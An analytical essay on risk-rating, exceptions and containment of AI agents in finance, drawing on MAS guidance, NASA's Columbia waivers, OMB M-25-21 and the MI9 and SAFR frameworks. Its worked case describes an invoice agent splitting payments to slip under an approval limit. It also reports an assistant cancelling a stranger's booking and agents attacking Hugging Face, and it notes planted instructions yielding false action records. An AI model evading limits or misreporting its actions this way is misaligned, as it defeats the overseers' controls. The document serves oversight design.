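MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that firms must weigh factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy they give the system. They must also keep an inventory that lists, among other things, each system's approved modes of use and the people accountable for it. A reviewer could test a rating against a system's inventory entry, because the entry commits the firm to a description of what the system is supposed to do.

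Firms should have their oversight, inventories and risk assessments ready from 7 October 2027, and the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control follow a year later, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). A firm could use that year to compare its new ratings with what its systems do, before the later expectations make a higher rating expensive. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so the criteria may change again.

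Both the EU and Singapore leave the first rating to the firm that bears its consequences. The EU uses a yes-or-no question about harm to people, which suits a legal duty but gives a second line little to assess once the answer is "no". Singapore's graded assessment can include harm to the firm itself, and a reviewer can challenge each factor separately.

### The case for measuring agents continuously

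Any tier system must handle agents that change after they are rated. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that regulators and companies should place each system on continuous scales and derive the tiers from those. The three scales they propose are *decision authority* (who makes the decision), *process autonomy* (how far the system runs without human intervention), and *accountability configuration* (how people and systems share responsibility for the outcome).

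Engin and Hand's examples show why a label can mislead. An algorithm that flags possible fraud for a person to review has little authority, however independently it runs. The same algorithm needs stronger safeguards once it declines transactions by itself. A system's authority can also grow without any change to its software. If clinicians come to trust an advisory system so much that they rarely override it, the system is in effect making the decisions, but its controls are still designed for a system that only gives advice. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override such systems.

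They compare tiers to the categories "overweight" and "obese", which doctors define by drawing lines at 25 and 30 on a continuous measure, body mass index. They also point out that lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the loan cut-off when the economy changes.

Engin and Hand would keep the AI Act's categories as a baseline and use continuous measures to adjust oversight within them. They warn that categories that shift with every small fluctuation would cause confusion. Their article is a commentary without data, and they accept that researchers still have to develop reliable measures of authority and accountability.

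The case for measurement is stronger than the case for movable thresholds, at least inside a company. A lender that relaxes its cut-off bears the losses, but operators who persuade someone to relax a tier boundary mostly save themselves work. JPMorgan's managers raised limits when traders breached them. That is a good reason to let an agent's measurements change freely while someone other than the operators controls the boundaries.

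### Checking the declared facts

The assurance team can challenge an agent's risk rating using the existing scale. It lists the facts the rating depends on, measures each one in the traces and other records, and reclassifies the agent if the measurements no longer support the rating.

Under the invoice company's rule, an agent rates high if it can pay an invoice above £10,000 without a person's approval, or if it pays more than £30 million a month in total without approval. The operators expect about 500 invoices a month above £10,000, worth £11.2 million in total. If managers approve all of these, the agent pays the remaining £24.8 million without approval, so it rates medium.

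That rating already takes the managers' approvals into account. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, the MAS draft distinguished between inherent risk, before controls, and residual risk, after controls. The invoice agent's inherent rating is high because without approvals it would pay all £36 million alone. Its residual rating is medium because of one control, the approvals. This can become circular if a control lowers an agent's tier and the lower tier no longer requires that control. The company can avoid that by recording both ratings and naming the approvals as a condition of the medium one.

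The team then checks the operators' declaration against the records for October.

| Declared fact | How the team measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves every invoice above £10,000 | Add up all payments for each invoice, across runs, and look for an approval before the first payment | 300 of 500 invoices had no approval |
| The agent pays £24.8 million a month without approval | Add up payments in the bank's ledger that have no matching approval | £32 million |
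| The agent cannot change suppliers' bank details | Check the permissions on its credentials and the supplier file's log of changes | Correct |
| The agent runs the model that the company tested | Compare the model requested with the model that answered | The vendor switched to a newer version on 9 October |
| Managers read an invoice before approving it | Compare when the manager opened the request with when she approved it | Unknown, as the traces have no opening time |

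The team shouldn't count an unknown as a pass, because a fact that nobody can measure is a weak reason for a lower tier. The operators can fix the gap by recording one more timestamp. Rating the agent high for this alone would be harsh, so the team might give the operators a month to add it.

### The 300 split invoices

The 300 invoices without approval average £24,000 each. The agent typically split each one into three payments of £8,000, so neither the approval step nor the operators' evaluator caught it. Searching for payments just below a limit, a common audit test for splitting, would also miss payments of £8,000. The team found the split payments by grouping payments by supplier and invoice number. It should also group them by purchase order, in case the agent or the supplier has altered the invoice number.

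Some split payments are legitimate, because a contract may provide for instalments as the goods arrive. The team excluded these from its count, and the operators should be able to dispute any that remain.

The 300 invoices come to £7.2 million a month. Managers approved only the other 200, worth £4 million, so a control that should have covered £11.2 million covered 36% of it. If the agent launched in March and has done the same since, about £58 million has gone out in eight months without the approval the company thought it had. Most of that money probably went to the right suppliers, but no manager checked, so the company should compare those payments with the suppliers' statements.

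Engin and Hand suggest measuring autonomy partly by the proportion of decisions that a system makes without human approval. The agent was supposed to act alone on 98.75% of invoices and did so on 99.5%, a difference that few people would notice on a dashboard. But the share of invoice value it acted on alone was supposed to be 69% and was actually 89%. The company therefore needs to measure autonomy by the value of invoices as well as the number of decisions.

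The agent may have split the payments because its operators told it to pay suppliers on time, approvals took three days, and it found that smaller payments went out immediately. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 the managing director of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, said financial institutions must be able to ensure that agents act within users' instructions, institutional policies and risk limits. This agent followed its instruction and kept every payment under the coded limit, but it defeated the policy that the limit was meant to enforce.

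The cause affects the repair, but the agent rates high regardless because it now fails both parts of the company's rule. The rating should describe the agent that is running now, even if the operators reply, as they may well be right to, that they can write a rule within a week that totals payments by invoice and that the agent will then deserve its medium rating again. The team can lower the rating after, say, two full months in which no invoice above £10,000 goes out without approval. It can check every invoice automatically, so it doesn't have to rely on a sample.

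### New tools, new models and growing volume

The team found the splitting by looking for it. Other changes can trigger reclassification as soon as they happen, provided someone has listed them in advance.

A new tool is the clearest reason to reassess an agent's risk. Suppose the operators want the agent to update suppliers' addresses, and the only available tool can edit the whole supplier file, including bank details. The agent could then change the account on file and pay the new account, and the check that payments go to the account on file would still pass. This one permission would undermine the company's main protection against fraud without changing the number or size of payments. The team should therefore reassess the agent before the operators switch on the tool, and also before they raise the agent's approval limit.

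A new model is harder to judge because the agent may behave better or worse with the same tools and limits. Engin and Hand note that updates can transform a system without anyone formally recategorising it. The invoice agent's vendor changed the model on 9 October without any action by the operators. The change alone doesn't justify a higher tier, but the team's earlier measurements now describe a different agent. Repeating them on the new model's first two weeks of traces, about 19,000 invoices, should show whether the agent splits payments more often or asks clerks for help less often.

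Growth in volume has no obvious starting date. If the managers' approvals worked as declared and the agent's unapproved payments grew by 2% a month from £24.8 million, those payments would pass the £30 million threshold in the tenth month without anyone deciding to run a high-risk agent. A warning set at £27 million would go off in the fifth month, giving the operators time to build the controls that the high tier requires. Engin and Hand recommend this kind of early warning, in which an organisation tracks a system's movement towards a threshold and acts before the system crosses it.

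An agent that hovers around £30 million could change tier every month, the instability Engin and Hand warn against. The company can prevent this by raising the rating at £30 million and lowering it only after three months below £27 million. The size of the gap is a matter of judgement. If it's too wide, an agent keeps expensive controls long after it has stopped needing them.

The company should also total the figures across agents that do the same job. If the operators run one agent for British suppliers and another for French ones, each paying £20 million a month without approval, both rate medium under the rule. But they may use the same model and instructions, so one fault could affect all £40 million.

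### Which tier applies during a dispute

Suppose the operators reject the team's count, and the two sides need ten working days to settle the dispute or take it to whoever has the final say. If the medium tier applies in the meantime and the team is right, about £3.4 million goes out without approval. The operators would also have a reason to keep arguing, because each day of delay postpones the higher tier's requirements.

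Applying the higher tier during a dispute gives the operators a reason to settle the facts quickly, but it also means the assurance team could burden them merely by raising a doubt. The company can limit this by requiring the team to show a specific difference between a declared fact and a measured one, for example with a list of 300 invoices that contradict the declaration. A general worry that the agent seems risky wouldn't be enough. The company can also end the provisional rating after ten working days unless the team has escalated the dispute.

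Some of the controls can start the same day. Using the team's list, the company can hold any invoice whose payments total more than £10,000 until a manager approves it. The operators can't build a daily check against an outside register overnight, so for that control the provisional tier can only start the deadline for building it. Until the check exists, the company must either grant an exception or reduce what the agent may do alone.

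### When a high rating is a mistake

Rating every agent high can lead to unnecessary controls, even if it seems cautious. ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, warned MAS that part of its draft guidelines could impose unnecessary burdens and impede innovation, and wanted oversight based on context, use and impact. A trade body can be expected to say this, but the objection has some force. The final guidelines accept basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm. The Straits Times gives examples such as proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes.

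Rating too many agents high can also weaken assurance of the agents that matter most. Suppose the assurance team has 450 hours a month for eight agents, and an agent rated high needs 120 hours while one rated medium needs 30. Two high agents and six medium ones need 420 hours, but eight high agents need 960. If the team split its time evenly among eight high agents, the invoice agent would get about 56 hours instead of 120, because time would go to agents that only draft reminders to suppliers.

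The higher tier is easy to justify for the invoice agent. It adds 90 hours of review a month, and managers need another 50 hours to approve 300 invoices at ten minutes each. At £60 an hour, that costs £8,400 a month, or about 0.12% of the £7.2 million that is now paid without approval. The extra work pays for itself if it stops roughly one misdirected £24,000 invoice every three months. These figures exclude the cost of building the register check and paying some suppliers later. The same 90 hours of review for the agent that drafts reminders would cost £5,400 a month and prevent little beyond the occasional rude email.

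A team that only raises ratings will also teach operators to avoid it. They might describe a new agent as an automated workflow, or not mention it at all. According to Mondaq, MAS's draft asked firms to identify their uses of AI consistently and to assign clear ownership of that work, including a designated control function. The assurance team could do part of this by listing every set of credentials that can make payments and asking who or what uses each one. It should also propose lower ratings when the facts support them. If the team sought a higher tier in all of its last twenty challenges, either operators consistently underrate their agents or the team has stopped looking for overrated ones.

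## Reviewing exceptions to the required controls

The invoice agent is now rated high, so it needs the daily check of suppliers' bank details against an outside register. The operators will take three months to build that check. The chief financial officer doesn't want clerks to pay 40,000 invoices a month by hand until then, and will probably grant an exception so that the agent can run without it. That is reasonable, but the assurance team's job gets harder if the check still isn't ready after three months and nothing has gone wrong, or if the company has a dozen exceptions that each looked reasonable to the person who signed them.

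### Exceptions, breaches, emergencies and accepted risks

Companies often record exceptions in the same register as three other things, which need different treatment.

| Entry | Example | What a reviewer needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | The agent runs without the register check until 28 February | Whether anything adequate replaces the check, and when the permission ends |
| Limit breach | The agent has a daily limit of £2 million and pays £2.3 million | Why the limit didn't hold, and whether it holds now |
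| Emergency change | A supplier's new invoice format confuses the agent on a Saturday night, and the operators correct its instructions before anyone else has tested the correction | Whether the tests took place afterwards |
| Risk acceptance | With every control working, a fraudster could still alter both the register and the supplier's file, and the chief financial officer signs to bear that risk | Whether the estimate of the remaining risk is still right |

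The company grants an exception before the agent runs without a control. If it records the £2.3 million day as an exception on the following Monday, it is approving a breach that has already happened. JPMorgan's managers did much the same when they raised limits that traders had already broken.

An emergency change only postpones a control. The company can give the operators two working days to have the change tested, and list it as an exception if they miss the deadline.

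Operators may be tempted to describe a missing control as an accepted risk, because a risk acceptance often has no end date. The chief financial officer should therefore sign separately for the extra risk that an exception creates, and that approval should expire when the exception does.

### What a reviewable exception records

The assurance team can review an exception only if its terms are specific enough that the team could find them wrong. Here are two versions of the same request.

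| Field | Too vague to review | Reviewable |
|---|---|---|
| Control waived | Bank detail checks | Daily comparison of every supplier's account with the outside register |
| Scope | Invoice agent | The invoice agent's payments of up to £10,000, with its current model and tools |
| Reason | Limited resources | The register's owner will not give the company automated access until 15 January |
| Compensating control | Enhanced monitoring | Before the agent pays an account that changed in the last 30 days, a clerk phones the supplier on the number in the original contract |
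| Owner | Finance | The chief financial officer, by name |
| Expiry | When resolved | 28 February |
| Evidence that ends it early | None | Three or more such payments in a month without a call beforehand, or a new tool that can edit the supplier file |

An exception justified by "limited resources" can be renewed any number of times, because that reason will be as true in a year as it is now. If the reason is instead that the company is waiting for access it expects by a certain date, the team can check on that date whether the company has it.

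A *compensating control* is a substitute that reduces the same risk as the missing control. More alerts for duplicate invoices would not compensate for the register check, which is meant to detect when a fraudster has replaced a supplier's account number. The phone calls address that risk, but only for recent changes, so they would miss an account number replaced in the summer. The chief financial officer should know this before signing.

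The company should also agree in advance what evidence would end the exception, because once the agent has been running for two months, the people who rely on it will be able to explain away almost any evidence against it.

### Checking that the clerk makes the calls

About 200 payments a month go to recently changed accounts. The December traces contain a "supplier called" entry for all 200, but the software writes that entry when a clerk ticks a box. The assurance team compares these entries with the phone system's log and finds 154 calls made before the payment, 31 made after it and 15 payments with no call. The compensating control therefore ran for 77% of the payments, and the other 46, worth about £41,000, went out without it.

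A weekly count explains the gap, because nearly all 46 fall in one week, when the clerk was on leave and nobody covered for her. When she came back, she made the calls she could and ticked the boxes for the rest. A monthly average would have made her look a bit careless every day, and the company would have retrained her when it needed a deputy to cover her absences.

The traces also allow a better control, in which the operators make the payment tool block payments to any recently changed account until the run contains the phone system's reference for a completed call. The team then only has to test that the software enforces this condition, for example by changing a dummy supplier's account and checking whether the payment stops. A completed call doesn't prove that the clerk asked the right question, so the team should still listen to a few calls.

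The team should reject any compensating control that leaves no record of whether it was carried out, such as a promise that managers will "pay closer attention."

### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

When a team goes without a required control for a year and nothing goes wrong, the control starts to look unnecessary. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented example. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a piece of insulating foam had breached its left wing 81.7 seconds after liftoff, about 16 days earlier.

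The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. Yet foam came off the fuel tank on almost every flight, and according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why. Managers came to treat foam strikes mostly as damage to repair between flights. After a large piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, they asked for an analysis of the cause but launched the next two missions, including Columbia's last, without waiting for it.

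The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". People relied on past success when they should have tested why the shuttle was not meeting its requirements. An independent team had warned NASA about this in 1999 and found weaknesses in how the shuttle programme tracked its waivers, NASA's term for exceptions. By 2003 the programme had more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years.

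Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Between the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia, 87 shuttle flights returned safely. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 3.4% per flight, or one loss in 29. Foam strikes that missed the vulnerable part of the wing also gave engineers little evidence about what would happen if one hit it.

### Why the Board wanted someone else to own the waivers

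NASA had safety offices throughout this period, but they depended on the programmes they checked. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding remained linked to those programmes. The commission that investigated Challenger asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set one up at headquarters in 1986, but its head did not get that authority, and safety work elsewhere still relied on the programmes for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003.

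The Board therefore recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick, in Flight International, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The same authority was to own both the requirements and the waivers. This matters because a programme that can rewrite a requirement never has to ask an outsider for permission to depart from it. At the invoice company, even if the assurance team decided every exception to the register check, it would lose that control if the operators could change "daily" to "periodic" in the company's standard.

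NASA placed an Independent Technical Authority in its Chief Engineer's office. The Return to Flight Task Group reviewed NASA's response and thought it met the intent of the Board's management recommendations, because technical requirements were now outside the shuttle managers' direct control, which provided a check on waivers (SpaceRef). The group could judge only whether the new structure was in place. NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center for independent testing, analysis and review (NASA, 2004). Its later management rules kept the principle but divided the authority among engineering, safety and medical staff, with funding separate from the programmes'. The shuttle flew without another fatal accident until it retired in 2011, but it made few flights in that time, and NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the orbiter in space, so the flight record isn't enough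 to tell how much the authority contributed.

### Twelve small risks

The arithmetic of exceptions is unkind to anyone who considers them one at a time. Suppose the company has 12 open exceptions across its agents, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an incident in any month, independently of the others. The chance that a month passes without an incident is 0.995 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 94%, so there is about a 6% chance of at least one. If the company renews all 12 for a year, the calculation covers 144 exception-months:

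1 − (1 − 0.005)^144 ≈ 51%

Each person who signs a one-year renewal takes on about a 6% risk of an incident, which may be acceptable, but across all the renewals the company is more likely than not to have one.

The total also depends on how quickly exceptions close. If the company grants two a month and closes none, it will have 34 by the twelfth month, and the chance of an incident over the year rises to about 75%. If it grants two a month but closes each after three months, the number open will settle at six, and the chance of an incident will be about 30% a year. Halving the number it grants would have the same effect as halving the time they stay open.

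The 0.5% figure is uncertain. If each exception's monthly risk were 0.1%, the risk over a year with 12 exceptions would be about 13%, and at 1% it would be about 76%. An operator who asks for a renewal because "we've had no problems in 12 months" is offering only weak evidence that the risk is low. A single exception with a monthly risk of 0.5% has a 94% chance of a year without problems, but one with a monthly risk of 5% still has a 54% chance.

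Independence is the other doubtful assumption. If several exceptions waive the same check, one fraudster may exploit all of them in the same week, so incidents will be rarer but larger. Exceptions can also undermine each other. The register exception relies on the clerk's phone calls. In January the supplier records team, which is short of staff, might get an exception from making those calls, on the grounds that the register check will catch any false account. Each compensating control is sensible on its own, but with both exceptions in force, neither check is done. The assurance team can find such pairs by listing every compensating control and checking whether another exception waives it. This takes an hour with 12 exceptions, but nobody who reviews them one by one will do it.

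### Waivers for high-impact AI in the US government

US federal agencies have a formal system of exceptions for AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' management, sets its current terms in memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a similar one from 2024. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, health, safety or access to services, or on critical infrastructure. This applies whether or not a person is involved in the decision. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and decisions on federal hiring and benefits.

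An agency must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI:

- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
- training for the people who use the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and appeal for people affected
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

An agency must safely stop any use that doesn't comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The memo doesn't set a maximum duration for pilots.

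The impact assessment includes something like a second-line review, in which someone inside the agency who took no part in development must look for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk, who then signs, but the reviewer cannot block the use of the AI. Vought encourages agencies to assign the signature to the official accountable for the result of the work, at the lowest appropriate level.

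Only the chief AI officer may waive a practice. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must confirm each waiver every year, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. When an agency keeps the use secret, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires it to publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each.

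Some of these terms are demanding, particularly publication. But a waiver needs no expiry date or compensating control, so even a conscientious officer could confirm the same waiver every year for a decade. The 2011 US guidance on bank models was stricter because it paired temporary exceptions with a deadline and limits on use. The chief AI officer must also promote the agency's use of AI, and so resembles a programme manager more than the authority that the Columbia investigators wanted.

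Agencies' use of the memo suggests it was still in force in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive at the Department of Homeland Security takes its definition of high-impact AI from M-25-21. The department's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, even its prohibitions, but not law or government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no public notice and no expiry date.

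### Few waivers, many reclassifications

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices. Their 2025 inventories list about 3,600 uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, and about 12% of these are high-impact. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, including 215 reported by the Department of Veterans Affairs.

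FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found almost no waivers in use. The Department of Energy, one of the few agencies with one, had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool was not rated high-impact, so the waiver may have been unnecessary, but it shows that a chief AI officer can waive the check on their own process.

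Agencies had other ways to avoid the required controls. The Department of Energy changed two deployed systems from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Veterans Affairs reported on the practices for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. Moving or retiring those four may be what the memo intends, if the agency really stopped using them. Across the government, agencies determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, many because the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported in August that the government's personnel office considered some tools that support the evaluation of job applicants likely to fall outside the high-impact category too.

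Some of these judgements are probably right, since a spelling checker in a benefits office does not decide benefits. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, but easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

Other agencies had gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring protocols unfinished. Two high-impact uses at the State Department had no information about an appeal process. These gaps are exceptions in practice, although nobody had recorded a reason or an end date for them. The inventories date from April, and the agencies may have filled these gaps since.

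Counting waivers alone would therefore understate the gaps in control. The invoice company can avoid this by listing lowered ratings, long pilots and missed deadlines next to its exceptions, because each leaves an agent running without a control that someone once thought it needed. A downgrade in the month before a control falls due deserves particular attention.

### Approve, record or let them expire

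The company still has to decide what the assurance team may do about an exception. If the team has to *approve* each one, nobody can waive a control merely because it is inconvenient. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted this arrangement at NASA. In 2002, a task force had proposed a milder version, in which an independent safety function would hold one of three keys to a launch. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent function should be able to stop preparations for a flight.

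Having the second-line team approve exceptions has drawbacks for a company that grants two a month. The team will later have to judge whether an exception it approved was a mistake. The chief financial officer can answer any criticism by saying that the team agreed. The team will also get more blame for an incident than for a delay, so it may refuse requests it should grant. If it is too busy, it may sign whatever arrives.

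If the team only *records* exceptions, the chief financial officer remains clearly responsible, and operators have less reason to hide anything. The independent reviewer under M-25-21 has roughly this role. A good record can have some influence if the board sees how many exceptions are open, how long each has been open and how often the company has renewed it. But JPMorgan kept trading after its systems recorded hundreds of breaches, and NASA kept flying the shuttle even though it knew about the foam.

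Under an *expiry* rule, the chief financial officer can grant an exception for up to 90 days without the team's consent, provided the record is complete, so urgent business can go ahead. The exception then lapses unless the team agrees that the evidence supports a renewal. The team can also end it early if the evidence named in the record appears, as it did with December's 46 payments. Expiry requires the operators, who know whether the check is nearly finished, to show why the exception should continue, whereas a team that only records exceptions has to persuade someone to end one.

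An expiry date works only if the company can tolerate what happens when the exception lapses. If the whole agent stopped on 1 March, the chief executive would quickly overrule the team. The record should therefore state that clerks will take over payments to recently changed accounts until the register check is ready. That moves about 200 payments a month to clerks and leaves the other 99.5% with the agent. The company also has to stop operators from replacing a lapsed exception with a new one under another title. It can do this by counting the total days each agent has run without each control, across all its exceptions.

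Expiry seems the best default of the three, though no study has compared them and the case for it rests on a few institutions' failures. Its weakness is that a bad exception can do damage in the first 90 days, before the team has any say. For a short list of controls, the company should require approval before an exception takes effect. The list should include the check that payments go to the account on file, because money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back. It should also include recording complete traces, because without them the team could not have discovered that the clerk was on leave.

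## Narrowing or suspending an agent's autonomy

When an exception lapses, an agent loses work on a date the company chose weeks earlier, but a suspected fault comes with less notice. Suppose that at 10:00 the assurance team finds that the invoice agent has paid several suppliers into accounts that don't match the suppliers' own statements. The statements may be out of date, or the agent may be misdirecting £50,000 an hour, nearly a quarter of the £214,000 it normally pays out across about 240 payments. The team puts the chance of a fault at 20% and needs about four hours to find out. The company has to decide what the agent may do until 14:00.

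### Steps between full autonomy and shutdown

The operators can shut the agent down, but they also have several milder choices.

| Step | What changes technically | What the invoice agent can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | The payment tool rejects anything above a smaller amount or beyond a smaller hourly total | Pay invoices of up to £1,000 alone | Small payments to wrong accounts |
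| Fewer tools | The operators remove a tool and withdraw the permission behind it | Pay suppliers, but not edit their files | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Approval before action | The payment tool holds each instruction until a person approves it | Prepare every payment | Errors that the approver misses |
| Read-only access | The agent's credentials let it look up records but not change or send anything | Draft payments for clerks to make | Errors in drafts that clerks copy |
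| Revoked credentials | The bank and the company's systems refuse the agent's keys | Run, but reach nothing | Payments that the bank has already accepted |
| Shutdown | The operators end the agent's processes on every server | Nothing | The same payments, and any copy or sub-agent still running |

The order is only approximate. If the agent has been editing supplier files wrongly, taking away its editing tool is less disruptive and more effective than lowering its payment limit.

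Each step works only if something outside the agent enforces it. Operators who lower the limit by rewriting the agent's instructions rely on the model to comply. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and then could not undo it. The commentary recommends that financial firms enforce transaction limits on their own servers, where an agent can't bypass them.

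Approval has a similar weakness. If a manager approves "invoice 4471" and the agent then fills in the account number, the approval doesn't cover the detail most likely to be wrong. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. If any of these changes after approval, the payment tool should refuse to pay.

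Revoking an agent's credentials or ending its process may not stop it immediately. Many systems issue keys that stay valid for several minutes after someone revokes the account behind them. Companies also run software that restarts any process that stops unexpectedly, so if an engineer ends the agent's process without disabling that software, the agent may be running again seconds later. Before a shutdown, the operators should save the agent's memory and current task, because investigators will need them. METR could not question the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

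### Graduated containment in MI9

*MI9*, the framework with the 36-point index of autonomy, also proposes four levels of containment. Its designers, who worked in model risk management at Barclays but wrote in their own names, worried that stopping an agent abruptly could do damage. If a bank stops a trading agent halfway through a strategy, the bank may be left holding a position without the trade meant to hedge it. If it blocks an agent that monitors risk, a whole trading desk may go unsupervised.

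The lowest level, *state-preserving monitoring*, lets the agent keep working while the system collects more records and asks a person to check high-risk decisions. *Planning intervention* lets the agent finish its current task but not start new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it. *Tool restriction* removes whole categories of tools and substitutes read-only versions where possible. *Execution isolation* moves the agent into a controlled environment whose tools return realistic replies without carrying out any actions. The framework reserves termination for critical violations that none of these can contain.

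Isolation would suit Tuesday's inquiry because the team could keep giving the agent real invoices and see which accounts it chose, with no money leaving the company. But the agent would treat the invoices as paid. If it wrote "paid" in the real ledger, or if its memory still listed them as settled after isolation ended, those suppliers would never receive their money, so the operators would have to discard everything the agent recorded in isolation.

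A software controller chooses the level based on the agent's risk tier and the seriousness of what it did. In the investment bank example, the system monitors a trading agent in the top risk tier more closely when the agent strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy, removes tools when it touches an instrument it has no permission to trade, and isolates it when its position exceeds 150% of its limit. The example gives no specific response to a position at 120% of the limit, but a second line familiar with JPMorgan's 330 breaches would want one.

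The framework also covers the permissions of *sub-agents*, which a parent agent creates to do part of its work. If the parent loses access to a tool, its sub-agents may have to lose it too, because otherwise the parent could delegate the forbidden step to them. When a sub-agent breaks a rule, the controller may monitor the parent more closely.

The evidence for this comes from 1,033 simulated scenarios. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and graded the results, so the tests did not involve containing a real agent. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts before they took effect. The better of two rival set-ups detected 94.0% and blocked 11.6%. The gap between detecting and blocking matters most for payments, where an alert is much less useful after the money has gone. The results also can't show whether stopping an agent halfway through a job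 is safe, and that concern was the reason for having levels.

When events arrive late, MI9's rule checker is designed to risk missing a violation rather than risk halting legitimate work, on the grounds that a mistaken halt often costs more. For the invoice agent, whether a mistaken halt costs more than a missed violation depends on the chance of a fault, the hourly loss it would cause and the cost of a halt.

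### A checkpoint before every action

On 3 July 2026 MAS published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), that focuses on the moment before an agent acts. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes a governance checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution, and notes that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

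Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) describes how the checkpoint works. Each proposed action has a *governance envelope*, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system checks that the envelope comes from a registered agent, then looks up the rules that apply, which may come from company policy, regulation or the customer's instructions. A *disposition engine* compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, or observe, which lets the action go ahead but flags it. An append-only log records the decision.

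*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that influence the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly a customer could suffer, how sensitive the matter is to regulators, and how unusual the action is. Under rules like these, the invoice agent could, without asking anyone, pay £900 into an account that a supplier has used for three years. If the account had changed yesterday, the agent would refer it to a clerk, because the payment would be unusual and hard to recover.

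A company with such a checkpoint can narrow an agent's autonomy without changing the agent. For example, someone can change one rule so that every payment, starting with the next one, escalates to a person and waits. The company also has to decide who may edit the rules. It could let the assurance team tighten any rule on its own authority, but not loosen one. The team could then act within minutes, but could not let the agent do anything its operators had never agreed to.

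Boksic reports that the paper acknowledges a weakness in the envelope. An attacker who has planted instructions in a document may get the agent to submit a false but internally consistent account of its actions. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that records traffic between systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress this, but the point is sound. Fintech News Singapore explains that a company can either build the checkpoint into the agent, which then produces the envelope itself, or place it in a gateway that intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. When the agent is under suspicion, the gateway is safer because it can check the payment instruction as well as the agent's description of it.

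The checkpoint can also fail. LatticeFlow AI, whose control list restates a January 2026 Singapore government framework for agents, recommends denying actions when supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy exists. That suits payments, which can usually wait a few hours, but not an agent that controls the temperature of a vaccine store, where the safe default is probably to keep the last setting and call someone.

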